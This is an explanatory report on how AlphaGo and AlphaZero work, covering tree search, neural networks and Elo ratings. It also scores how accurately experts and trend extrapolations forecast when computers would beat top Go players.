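# What experts and developers expected of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and what happened

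## The programs, the matches and how playing strength is measured

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence company in London, and in March 2016 in Seoul it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade earlier than many experts thought possible, though he runs DeepMind and so is not an independent source. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. After a few hours of training, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish and the champion shogi program Elmo. Judging how foreseeable these results were requires knowing what people predicted and on what basis, as well as how such programs choose a move and what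 a rating of, say, 3,140 means.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. They try to capture the opponent's stones or surround empty space to make points of territory (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). Stones never move, and a connected group leaves the board only when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with more points wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called komi. In DeepMind's matches komi was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws.

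### Why the chess method failed in Go

A program could play chess or Go perfectly by following every possible line to its end. The number of lines is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. That is about 10^124 lines for chess and 10^360 for Go. No computer can list all the lines in either game, so the number of lines alone does not explain why a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 but computers took almost two more decades to beat top Go players. Chess programs can play well without following every line to its end because they can stop partway and estimate which side is ahead.

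Alpha-beta search is the classical way for a program to look ahead. The program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, down to some depth, where it estimates who stands better. It then works back from these estimates, assuming that each side picks the line best for itself. It saves work by skipping lines that cannot change its choice. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best defence. If the first reply it examines to move B costs it a knight, it can drop B without examining the other replies, because the opponent already has an answer that makes B worse than A.

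The estimate at the bottom comes from an evaluation function, the part of a program that judges a position without playing it out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish as a weighted sum. Programmers choose features of the position, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and give each a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program then adds up the weighted features: v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where v is the estimate, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first plays out any pending captures and checks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design.

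Both halves of the scheme worked poorly in Go. Looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means about 1.5 million final positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. With ideal pruning the counts drop to roughly 2,400 and 125,000, and the gap widens with every further move. Evaluation was probably the bigger problem. Just counting pieces is a useful way to evaluate a chess position, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group of them is an asset or already dead may depend on fighting that comes dozens of moves later. Grosse and Ba add in *Lecture 22* that Go endgames are too complicated to solve exactly, whereas endgames had been a major strength of chess programs. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers believed a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach.

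A comparison in the same paper supports the view that judgement was the main obstacle. When AlphaGo beat its first professional opponent, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, even though Go is the harder game.

### The parts of the new method

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up from 2006, estimates the value of a position without an evaluation function. The program plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends and the score is easy to count. One such playout is called a rollout, and the average result of many rollouts serves as the estimate. Used alone, rollouts gave only weak amateur play. The program therefore also builds a tree of the moves it has tried, recording how many trials went through each move and their average result. Each new trial starts at the current position and follows the moves with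 the highest average result plus a bonus for moves with few trials. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position, estimates its value and updates the record of every move on the path. More trials therefore go to the moves that have done best so far. The choice of move would converge on perfect play with unlimited trials, but with the number a 2015 computer could manage, the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs.

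A policy network is a neural network that gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. A neural network is essentially a very large formula with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, the kind that had recently transformed image recognition. They process the board as a 19 × 19 picture and detect the same local patterns everywhere on it.

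A value network takes the same picture and returns a single number, an estimate of the chance of winning. It serves the same purpose as the chess programmer's weighted sum, but it learns the relevant features in training, so nobody has to write them down. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the policy network narrows the search to the most likely moves, and the value network shortens it by estimating the winner without searching to the end of the game.

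In self-play, a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. This provides as many games as the computers can generate. Unlike training by imitation, which rewards a program for resembling experts, self-play rewards it for winning.

### How AlphaGo Fan put them together

AlphaGo Fan is the version that played Fan Hui, three times European champion, in October 2015. Silver and colleagues built it in stages, starting with human games. They trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human's move in 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an internet Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. They also trained a much cruder policy for use in rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly, but it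 picked a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

In the second stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less. After a day and about 1.28 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without any search, choosing moves according to its probabilities, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

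The researchers then trained the value network on games that the improved policy played against itself. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 30 million positions from complete games contain far fewer than 30 million independent examples. To fix this, they generated 30 million separate self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the improved policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

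Search joined the pieces during play. In each trial the program follows, at every position, the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of trials it has had. A move with P = 0.40 starts with twenty times the bonus of a move with P = 0.02, but after 19 trials its bonus is no larger than that of the second move, if the second move is still untried. From then on, it needs good results to get more trials. At the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the outcome of one fast rollout. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which weights the two equally, and this version won at least 95% of games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. When time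 is up, the program plays the move with the most trials.

This search used the policy network trained to imitate humans because it worked better there than the self-play version, although the self-play version easily beat it head to head. Silver and colleagues suggest that people spread their attention over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo Fan therefore still relied on what it had learned from human games when choosing a move. Its networks also received a few inputs that encoded Go knowledge, such as whether a common capturing sequence (a "ladder") would succeed. In 2017, DeepMind tested whether the human games were necessary by training without them.

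### Elo ratings, dan grades and handicap stones

The Elo scale, named after the chess master Arpad Elo, expresses playing strength as a number of which only differences matter. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.316, so E ≈ 1/1.316 ≈ 0.76. To get from a score to a rating difference, turn the formula round: d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, the logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, and the difference is about 241 points.

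| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 241 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

DeepMind's Go papers print the formula with the exponential function exp where the power of ten belongs. As printed, it would give a player with a 230-point lead a 64% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues equate that lead with a 79% chance, which is what the power of ten gives, so the ratings themselves follow the usual scale.

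AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui show how much an Elo figure depends on which games are counted. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, a score for which the formula gives an infinite rating difference. It won five faster, informal games by only 3–2. Together, that is eight wins in ten, or 80%, which corresponds to a difference of 241 points. The researchers included all ten games in their rating calculation, ignoring the difference in time limits, and got 3,140 for AlphaGo and 2,908 for Fan Hui, a difference of 232. Ten games is a small sample, though. If two players were exactly equal, a given one would still win eight or more games out of ten about 5% of the time, and four or more out of five about 19% of the time.

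A program's rating also depends on which opponents it plays. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo's ratings come out unrealistically high if they are based only on games between its own versions, so they added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. Between versions, the ratings predict results well. The researchers rated AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned without human games, at 5,185 and its predecessor AlphaGo Master at 4,858. That difference predicts a score of 87% for Zero, which won a 100-game match against Master 89–11. It is much less certain that a 327-point gain measured between versions would improve results against a human opponent as much.

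Go players have an older system of ranks. Learners start at a high kyu number and count down to 1 kyu, then go up through the amateur dan grades from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. The two dan scales are easy to confuse. Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, was rated 2,908 on DeepMind's scale, while Pachi, an amateur 2 dan, was rated 1,298.

Handicap stones measure the gap between two players more directly. The weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move, usually about one stone per grade of difference among amateurs. In DeepMind's test tournament, White kept the komi in handicap games, so four stones were worth three free moves. The four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating from 1,929 to 2,526, Zen's from 1,888 to 2,413 and Pachi's from 1,298 to 1,756, or about 150 to 200 points per free move.

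Grades convert only roughly to rating points. Silver and colleagues estimate that one amateur dan is worth roughly 230 points, but in their own results Crazy Stone (6 dan on KGS) and Pachi (2 dan) are 631 points apart, or about 158 per grade. The versions that earned those grades online may have differed from the ones in the tournament. Still, a program described as "three stones stronger" than another could be anywhere from about 450 to 700 points ahead.

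### The matches, October 2015 to December 2018

Publication dates matter as much as results here, because forecasters could use only what was public. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, about six weeks before the match in Seoul. Before the announcement, the strongest Go programs that outsiders knew about played at amateur level.

The results for the later Go programs come from Silver and colleagues, and the publication date comes from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The score against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, comes from a University of Alberta course timeline. AlphaZero has two sets of results. DeepMind posted a first paper in December 2017, on the 5th according to ChessBase's *The future is here*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert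 and colleagues, gave the full evaluation a year later. DeepMind announced that paper in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), one day before the journal's date for it. Wins and losses below are those of DeepMind's program.

| Made public | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 (played 5–9 October 2015) | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
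| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| 5 December 2017 | AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| 5 December 2017 | AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
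| 5 December 2017 | AlphaZero (Go) | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60–40 |
| 6 December 2018 | AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| 6 December 2018 | AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| 6 December 2018 | AlphaZero (Go) | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

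## Collecting the forecasts made about computer Go

Forecasts about computer Go are harder to find and check than the dates of AlphaGo's wins, because people made them in newspaper interviews, on mailing lists and in forum threads, and seldom said exactly what would count as the forecast coming true.

### What to record about a forecast

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know who made it, when, what exact event it was about and how much effort it assumed. People often leave out the effort, which mattered a lot in Go because small teams wrote the earlier programs, whereas 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Somebody who said "ten years" in 2014 may have meant ten years of small teams working at the usual pace.

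Miles Brundage, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, had a similar problem when he marked his own predictions. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explains that he had given an 80% chance that by the end of 2017 some system would reach a median score of 300–500% across a set of Atari video games, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester. A system called Ape-X scored 434%, so he marked the forecast true. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best comparable result with the earlier amount was 223%. Whether the forecast was true depended on how much computing power a system was allowed to use, which he had not specified.

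A bet can make a forecast easier to check, but still leave terms to be settled. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, surveyed Go programmers and others about when a program would first reach amateur 1 dan. According to computer-go.info, a site that records computer Go events, John Tromp found the answers too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. Although they had agreed on the event, deadline and stake, in 2010 they still had to negotiate the number of games, the time limits and the hardware. The original terms allowed any machine that Cook could bring to the playing site. They agreed to limit its value to $5,000, and then to let Cook use a remote computer after the first two games. The program also had to beat a stronger player than when the bet was made, because Tromp had improved from 1 kyu to European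 2 dan.

Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012, so Cook was off by about a year, perhaps less. Zen had reached 3 dan on the KGS server in 2009, which suggests that it could already have beaten Tromp, but its author kept it out of the 2010 match. The American Go E-Journal treated the second match as a test of when computers would reach "international shodan" (1 dan), but the first match had tested only the program Cook could get.

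Forecasts about top players also require care in choosing the event to test them against. A forecast of "2017" is two years late if the event is AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, one year late if it is the win over Lee Sedol, and correct if it is the win over Ke Jie, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates to May 2017.

### Forecasts from 1997 to 2012

The most famous bad forecast dates from two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That was a fair description of the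 programs of 1997, but it didn't show how fast they would improve.

Bettors thought differently. Three weeks after the article, Finney (1997) reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Computers and games*. The game's players put the chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. A probability has no error in years, but it can be given a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. This forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would earn 0.25. That is a decent score for a forecast made nearly twenty years ahead, and the odds make Hut look like an outlier even that summer. Finney took them to mean that a computer champion was not likely soon.

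Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, came closest of the early forecasters to the right date, though partly for the wrong reasons. In 2007 he expected a machine to reach the top level of play in about ten years. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints long extracts from a Wired article, adds that he favoured alpha-beta search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would "play a significant role" in beating the best humans. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* summarises his plan as the Deep Blue approach applied to Go. A blogger replied in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction, and AlphaGo did use it. But Hsu also wanted a program that evaluated positions as well as searching, and AlphaGo used its value network to evaluate positions.

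In August 2008 a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the 8 dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Robert Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, tried to work out how long the rest of the climb would take:

- One of MoGo's programmers said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the undoubled version, which Hearn took to be worth half a stone.
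- One full stone therefore needed four times the computation, or about four years if computers doubled in power every two years.
- Kim thought that a game at eight stones would be hard, so Hearn put the gap at eight stones.
- Eight stones at four years each is 32 years, which gives 2040.

The conversion in the first step is sound. A 63% score is worth about 92 Elo points, so a full stone is worth about 185, within the range of 150 to 200 points per free move in DeepMind's later tests. But the calculation counts only faster hardware. Hearn knew this and guessed that better algorithms might take a decade off. He also said that 32 years seemed surprisingly long, since ten felt intuitively reasonable. The actual wait was eight years, two fewer than his intuitive estimate and 24 fewer than he had calculated.

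Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made a better calculation in 2011. He extrapolated the trend in the programs' actual strength, which reflected both better methods and faster machines, and calculated that they would catch up with the best humans in 2015. Brundage notes that this was one year off.

In 2012 the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, with handicaps of five and then four stones. Afterwards, in the forum thread *Provocative Question*, Althöfer asked when professionals would start taking handicaps from computers. One player guessed that the first computer win over a professional in an even game was about ten years off. Another thought that a professional might lose in six or seven years even with a handicap, which would be much harder for the computer than winning an even game. A third gave no date but said that solid professional strength would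 need a new approach, because nobody had yet built a good evaluation function. That diagnosis proved more accurate than most of the dates. Althöfer also recalled that several programmers had told him one or two years earlier that Monte Carlo tree search would soon reach its limit. He had believed them but was now unsure.

### Forecasts from 2014 and 2015

In May 2014, a Wired reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. His answer was later widely quoted. The reporter thought even this might be too optimistic, according to the extracts in *The Mystery of Go*. The reporter also found that programmers almost unanimously expected computers to win eventually, while many in the Go community doubted they ever would.

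One reader commented under that blog post that he agreed with ten years, but that the date was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research, which later changed. Another, Alex Lamb, asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error. He said this would not match the best programs, but AlphaGo later succeeded with both techniques. Hsu's date was nearly right, though he was wrong about much of the method.

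The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same number in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. His forecast was conditional on that trend and left open whether a large company might break it.

Some of the best-placed specialists gave no date, so their forecast cannot be scored. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans. They came closer to forecasting AlphaZero when they wrote that one program might soon be able to conquer any game. Researchers had tried to make programs that learn any game from its rules, including by playing against themselves, but had not found a truly successful way to do it. The three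 expected the program to succeed by using statistics over random moves, without acquiring knowledge of the game, whereas AlphaZero relied on learning.

Some forecasts in early 2015 were more optimistic. Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when a superhuman Go program would exist. Bowling said it would take five years at most. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, reported that experts at a gathering at about that time had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. This is the clearest example of a forecast that explicitly took effort into account, though it gave no date. In January 2015 Brundage predicted "big progress" on Go by DeepMind. He named the right company but didn't specify what level of play would count as big progress.

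Bowling gave his answer in conversation, and Brundage published it in February 2016, after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui had become public. This weakens it as evidence, because people tend to remember and repeat forecasts that turned out well. If Bowling had said fifteen years, his answer might never have been published.

The votes in a 2015 forum poll avoid this problem because they were recorded before anyone outside a small circle knew about AlphaGo. In June, phillip1882 (2015) posted the poll *when do you think computers 9 dan?* on a Go forum and asked members to choose a year. Of 21 voters, three chose 2020, eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later, so the median was 2025. Voting closed on 3 October, two days before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui. The earliest option was 2020, so nobody could choose the right year, and anyone who expected 2017 had to vote for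 2020 instead. Members also disagreed about whether "9 dan" meant a professional grade or a rank on an internet server. Still, only three voters chose the earliest year available.

One member of that forum refused to name a year because Go programs, he argued, had advanced in unpredictable jumps when somebody found a new idea. He then suggested that a neural network might propose a few candidate moves and Monte Carlo tree search might decide among them. Within months, AlphaGo was combining its policy network and search in much the same way.

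### The errors in years

The table scores the forecasts that give a date or a limit. The last column is the forecast year minus 2016, the year the public learned that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and watched it beat Lee Sedol. A plus sign means the machine came sooner than the forecaster expected.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Effort or trend assumed | Year implied | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
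| Hut, 1997 | A computer beats humans at Go | Not stated | 2097 or later | +81 or more |
| Hsu, 2007 | A machine beats the best players | Deep Blue's approach | 2017 | +1 |
| Hearn's calculation, 2008 | A program as strong as Kim (8 dan) | Faster hardware, same method | 2040 | +24 |
| Hearn's intuition, 2008 | The same | Not stated | 2018 | +2 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Programs pass the best players | Past progress continues | 2015 | −1 |
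| Forum player, 2012 | First even-game win over a professional | Not stated | 2022 | +6 |
| Coulom, 2014 | A win without a handicap | Not stated | 2024 | +8 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A program beats the world champion | Past progress continues | 2024 | +8 |
| Bowling, early 2015 | A superhuman program exists | Not stated | 2020 at the latest | Within the limit |
| Forum poll, 2015 (median) | Computers reach 9 dan | Not stated | 2025 | +9 |

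Excluding Bowling, who gave only a limit, the forecasts have a median error of eight years and a mean error of over fifteen. Without Hut's forecast, the mean falls to about seven. Among Hsu, Yamashita and Coulom, who had all built leading game programs or entered them in competition, the median error is one year. AlphaGo came eight or nine years earlier than the 2014 and 2015 forecasts that name a year. A writer could accurately quote Hut and Coulom to show that nobody expected AlphaGo so soon, or Yamashita and Hsu to show that it arrived on schedule.

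The size of the error depends far more on the forecaster than on the match used as the test. Measured against Ke Jie's defeat in 2017, Hsu's forecast is exactly right, Coulom's is off by seven years and Yamashita's is two years too early.

Five of these forecasts, made between 2007 and 2014, were for "ten years". When people give the same interval whatever the date, the error depends mainly on when they answer. Hsu gave his answer nine years before the event and missed by one year, while Coulom gave his less than two years before it and missed by eight. Hsu's answer was closer partly because of lucky timing, so it doesn't show that he understood the problem better, especially as he expected a different kind of program.

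Brundage argues that formal models generally beat intuition in technology forecasting. Yamashita's calculation supports him, but Hearn's does not, since Hearn's gut feeling was far more accurate than his arithmetic. Hearn's calculation did worse than Yamashita's because Hearn assumed the method would stay the same when it had just changed, whereas Yamashita extended a trend that already included such changes.

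### How "maybe ten years" became "a decade early"

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. They did not name the experts. The research paper, published in Nature that week, made much the same claim about beating any professional on a full-sized board. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported on the day of the announcement that "many" had predicted another ten years or more.

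A day later, *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* (Oremus, 2016) connected the figure to the Wired article of May 2014. Oremus attributed the guess to Crazy Stone's "creators", although Coulom gave the answer in the article, and he left out Coulom's reluctance to predict. Brundage named Coulom when he discussed the claim a month later. DeepMind's staff may have had other people in mind, but this can't be checked because they gave no names.

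The announcement differs from Coulom's actual words in three ways. "At least" replaces his "maybe", and "experts" replaces one programmer. The ten years are also counted from January 2016, which moves the expected date from 2024 to 2026 or later. By Coulom's own figure, the match in Seoul came eight years and two months early. It came a full decade early only if the count starts in January 2016.

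Hassabis repeated the claim in his anniversary article in March 2026, attributing it to "many experts". He applied it to defeating a world champion, but Coulom's forecast was about winning without a handicap. The difference hardly affects Coulom's score, because AlphaGo reached both milestones within six months of each other, but readers of the 2026 article cannot tell that the best-known forecast behind the claim was about a different milestone.

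A date around 2025 was not an unusual forecast in 2015. It was the median answer in the forum poll, whose voters had no reason to favour DeepMind. The claim that "many experts" believed it is weaker, because most of those voters were anonymous amateurs, and 21 is a small sample even of amateurs.

### Was anybody really surprised?

Brundage objected in a blog post, *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (28 February 2016), that he knew of no rigorous effort to find out what experts expected. He called the evidence for a distant date cherry-picked and unscientific. He and others had said before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic, and he offered Bowling, Champandard and Yamashita as counterexamples.

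He is right about the missing poll. Cook's 1997 survey was almost twenty years old, and Hearn, who asked a computer Go mailing list for predictions before giving a talk, admitted that his poll was not very scientific. But Brundage's counterexamples are also a selection, and there are few of them, so they show that expert opinion was divided but not that Coulom's view was unusual.

The reactions in January 2016 suggest that experts had not expected AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs. David Fotland had been writing Go programs since before 1997, when he told The New York Times that brute-force search was worthless for the game. Scientific American reported that he called AlphaGo's leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who had written one of the two programs in a 1970 computer Go game, spoke of a "large,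 sudden jump in strength". Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Fotland was describing a rival's program.

Both men were talking about the size of the jump, though, not its date. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo stood about 1,200 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Yamashita's trend implied that the best programs would be close to the top professionals by late 2015. The known programs were still strong amateurs then, so his forecast looked like a failure until DeepMind announced AlphaGo, which made up the difference all at once. Yamashita was nearly right about the date, but his trend did not show how the programs would get there.

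Brundage accepts that some experts were surprised, and that Coulom was "hardly ignorant" of the subject. He argues that people were extrapolating from a trend set by small teams with modest hardware and data, and that a much larger effort was always likely to beat that trend and perhaps brought the win forward by a few years. This seems the most plausible reading of the record, but it is difficult to test because almost none of the forecasters wrote down what effort they assumed. A useful poll would have asked the developer of every program in a major tournament in, say, 2014 when a program would beat a top professional in an even match, both if teams stayed as they were and if a company like Google put twenty people on the problem. Coulom might well have given very different answers for the two cases.

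## Extrapolating the earlier record of Go programs

Go programs had played in public for decades before AlphaGo, often against people of known strength, so a forecaster in 2015 could have drawn a trend from their results without asking for anyone's opinion. Yamashita did this in 2011. Repeating the exercise with results up to 2015 shows how useful such a trend could have been and how much the forecast depends on the years included.

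### The record up to 2015

The clearest results from the 1990s come from handicap games. The winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, then played strong players in their early teens, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, but very unevenly. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and during another three years it did not change.

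From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, chess programs could use extra power to look further ahead, but Go programs had no effective way to use it. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search made this possible, because a program can divide its trials among many processors. Grace found from several sets of data from the KGS server that the ranks of the leading programs there then rose by around one grade a year.

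Fitting a line requires putting ranks and handicap results on one scale. Here 1 dan counts as 1, 2 dan as 2, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1 and so on. For handicap games, computer-go.info treats one amateur grade as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone. It counts a 9 dan professional as equal to a 9 dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½ amateur grades. If a 9 dan professional gives a program four stones and loses, the program's strength is therefore about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan.

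| Year | Result | Grade on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | GNU Go, a program of the older type, plays at about 7 kyu | −6 |
| 2008 | MoGo beats an 8 dan professional with nine stones | 0 |
| 2009 | Zen reaches 3 dan on KGS | 3 |
| 2011 | Zen reaches 5 dan on KGS | 5 |
| 2012 | Zen beats a 9 dan professional with four stones | 5.5 |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone is at 6 dan on KGS | 6 |

The 2006 figure is the least certain. Clark and Storkey (2014) guessed in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that GNU Go played at 6 to 8 kyu in their tests, and the figure assumes that the program was about as strong eight years earlier. The handicap results come from very few games, played on very different computers. MoGo ran on a supercomputer in 2008, while the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on dual-core laptops.

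Still, progress clearly slowed after 2011. Zen rose two grades between 2009 and 2011, and the best programs rose only one more in the next four years. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated the state of the art with Crazy Stone's win over a top professional, and the handicap was still four stones.

### Where the line reaches the top

The usual way to fit a straight line is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points as small as possible. For the four points from 2009 to 2015, the best line rises 0.47 grades a year and passes through their average, which is 4.9 dan in late 2011. The top professionals are at 9, another 4.1 grades up. At 0.47 grades a year that takes 8.7 years, so the line reaches them in 2020. Other windows give very different years:

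| Points used | Grades gained per year | Year the line reaches 9 dan |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | 2.2 | 2012 |
| 2006–2015 | 1.3 | 2015 |
| 2009–2012 | 0.9 | 2016 |
| 2009–2015 | 0.5 | 2020 |
| 2011–2015 | 0.2 | 2028 |

A forecaster in 2015 could rule out the first line, because 2012 had passed. The line through all six points gives almost the right date but fits the recent results badly. It puts the best programs of 2015 at 8.4 dan, more than two grades above their actual rank. Someone looking at the graph would probably have given the last few points more weight and picked a date in the 2020s. Brundage thinks Yamashita, too, would probably have changed his calculation if he had redone it in early 2015.

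The slowest line, through 2011–2015, is also the most sensitive to changes in the data. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a stable 5 dan on KGS as level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. If the 2015 point moves from 6 dan to 5, the line slopes slightly downwards and never reaches 9 dan.

An extrapolation depends as much on the remaining gap to top human play as on the rate of improvement. Bostrom's forecast of a decade at one dan a year, about the rate Grace had found, implied a gap of ten dan, whereas the four-stone games suggested three and a half. He may have counted each professional grade as a full dan, which would give roughly his figure.

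His larger gap was plausible, because the handicap scale may be wrong near the top. Under computer-go.info's conversion, Fan Hui's rank of professional 2 dan was equivalent to 6⅔ amateur dan, less than one grade above Crazy Stone. On DeepMind's Elo scale he was 979 points above it, or more than four grades at 230 points each. Some of this discrepancy may come from DeepMind's test, in which the programs had only about five seconds a move and Fan Hui's rating depended on ten games against one opponent. But if the top professionals were three grades higher than the handicap games implied, the 2009–2015 line would reach them in 2027 instead of 2020.

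### Neural networks that predicted expert moves

Two groups published a new approach in December 2014. Both trained convolutional networks to predict the next move in games between strong players, then had the networks play by choosing the most probable move, without looking ahead.

Earlier move predictors had played badly. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, describe one that lost consistently to GNU Go and another that players rated at 10 to 15 kyu. Their own eight-layer network predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games by strong players on KGS. It won 85–91% of its games against GNU Go, depending on the training data and scoring rules, and 12–14% against Fuego, a much stronger program that used Monte Carlo tree search and had ten seconds a move. They estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu. Training had taken about four days on one graphics processor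 (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel.

The other group included researchers from Google DeepMind. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a twelve-layer network that predicted 55.2% of moves. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52% on a sample of the same positions. The network played about as well as Pachi limited to 10,000 rollouts a move, but it won only 11% of games when Pachi had 100,000.

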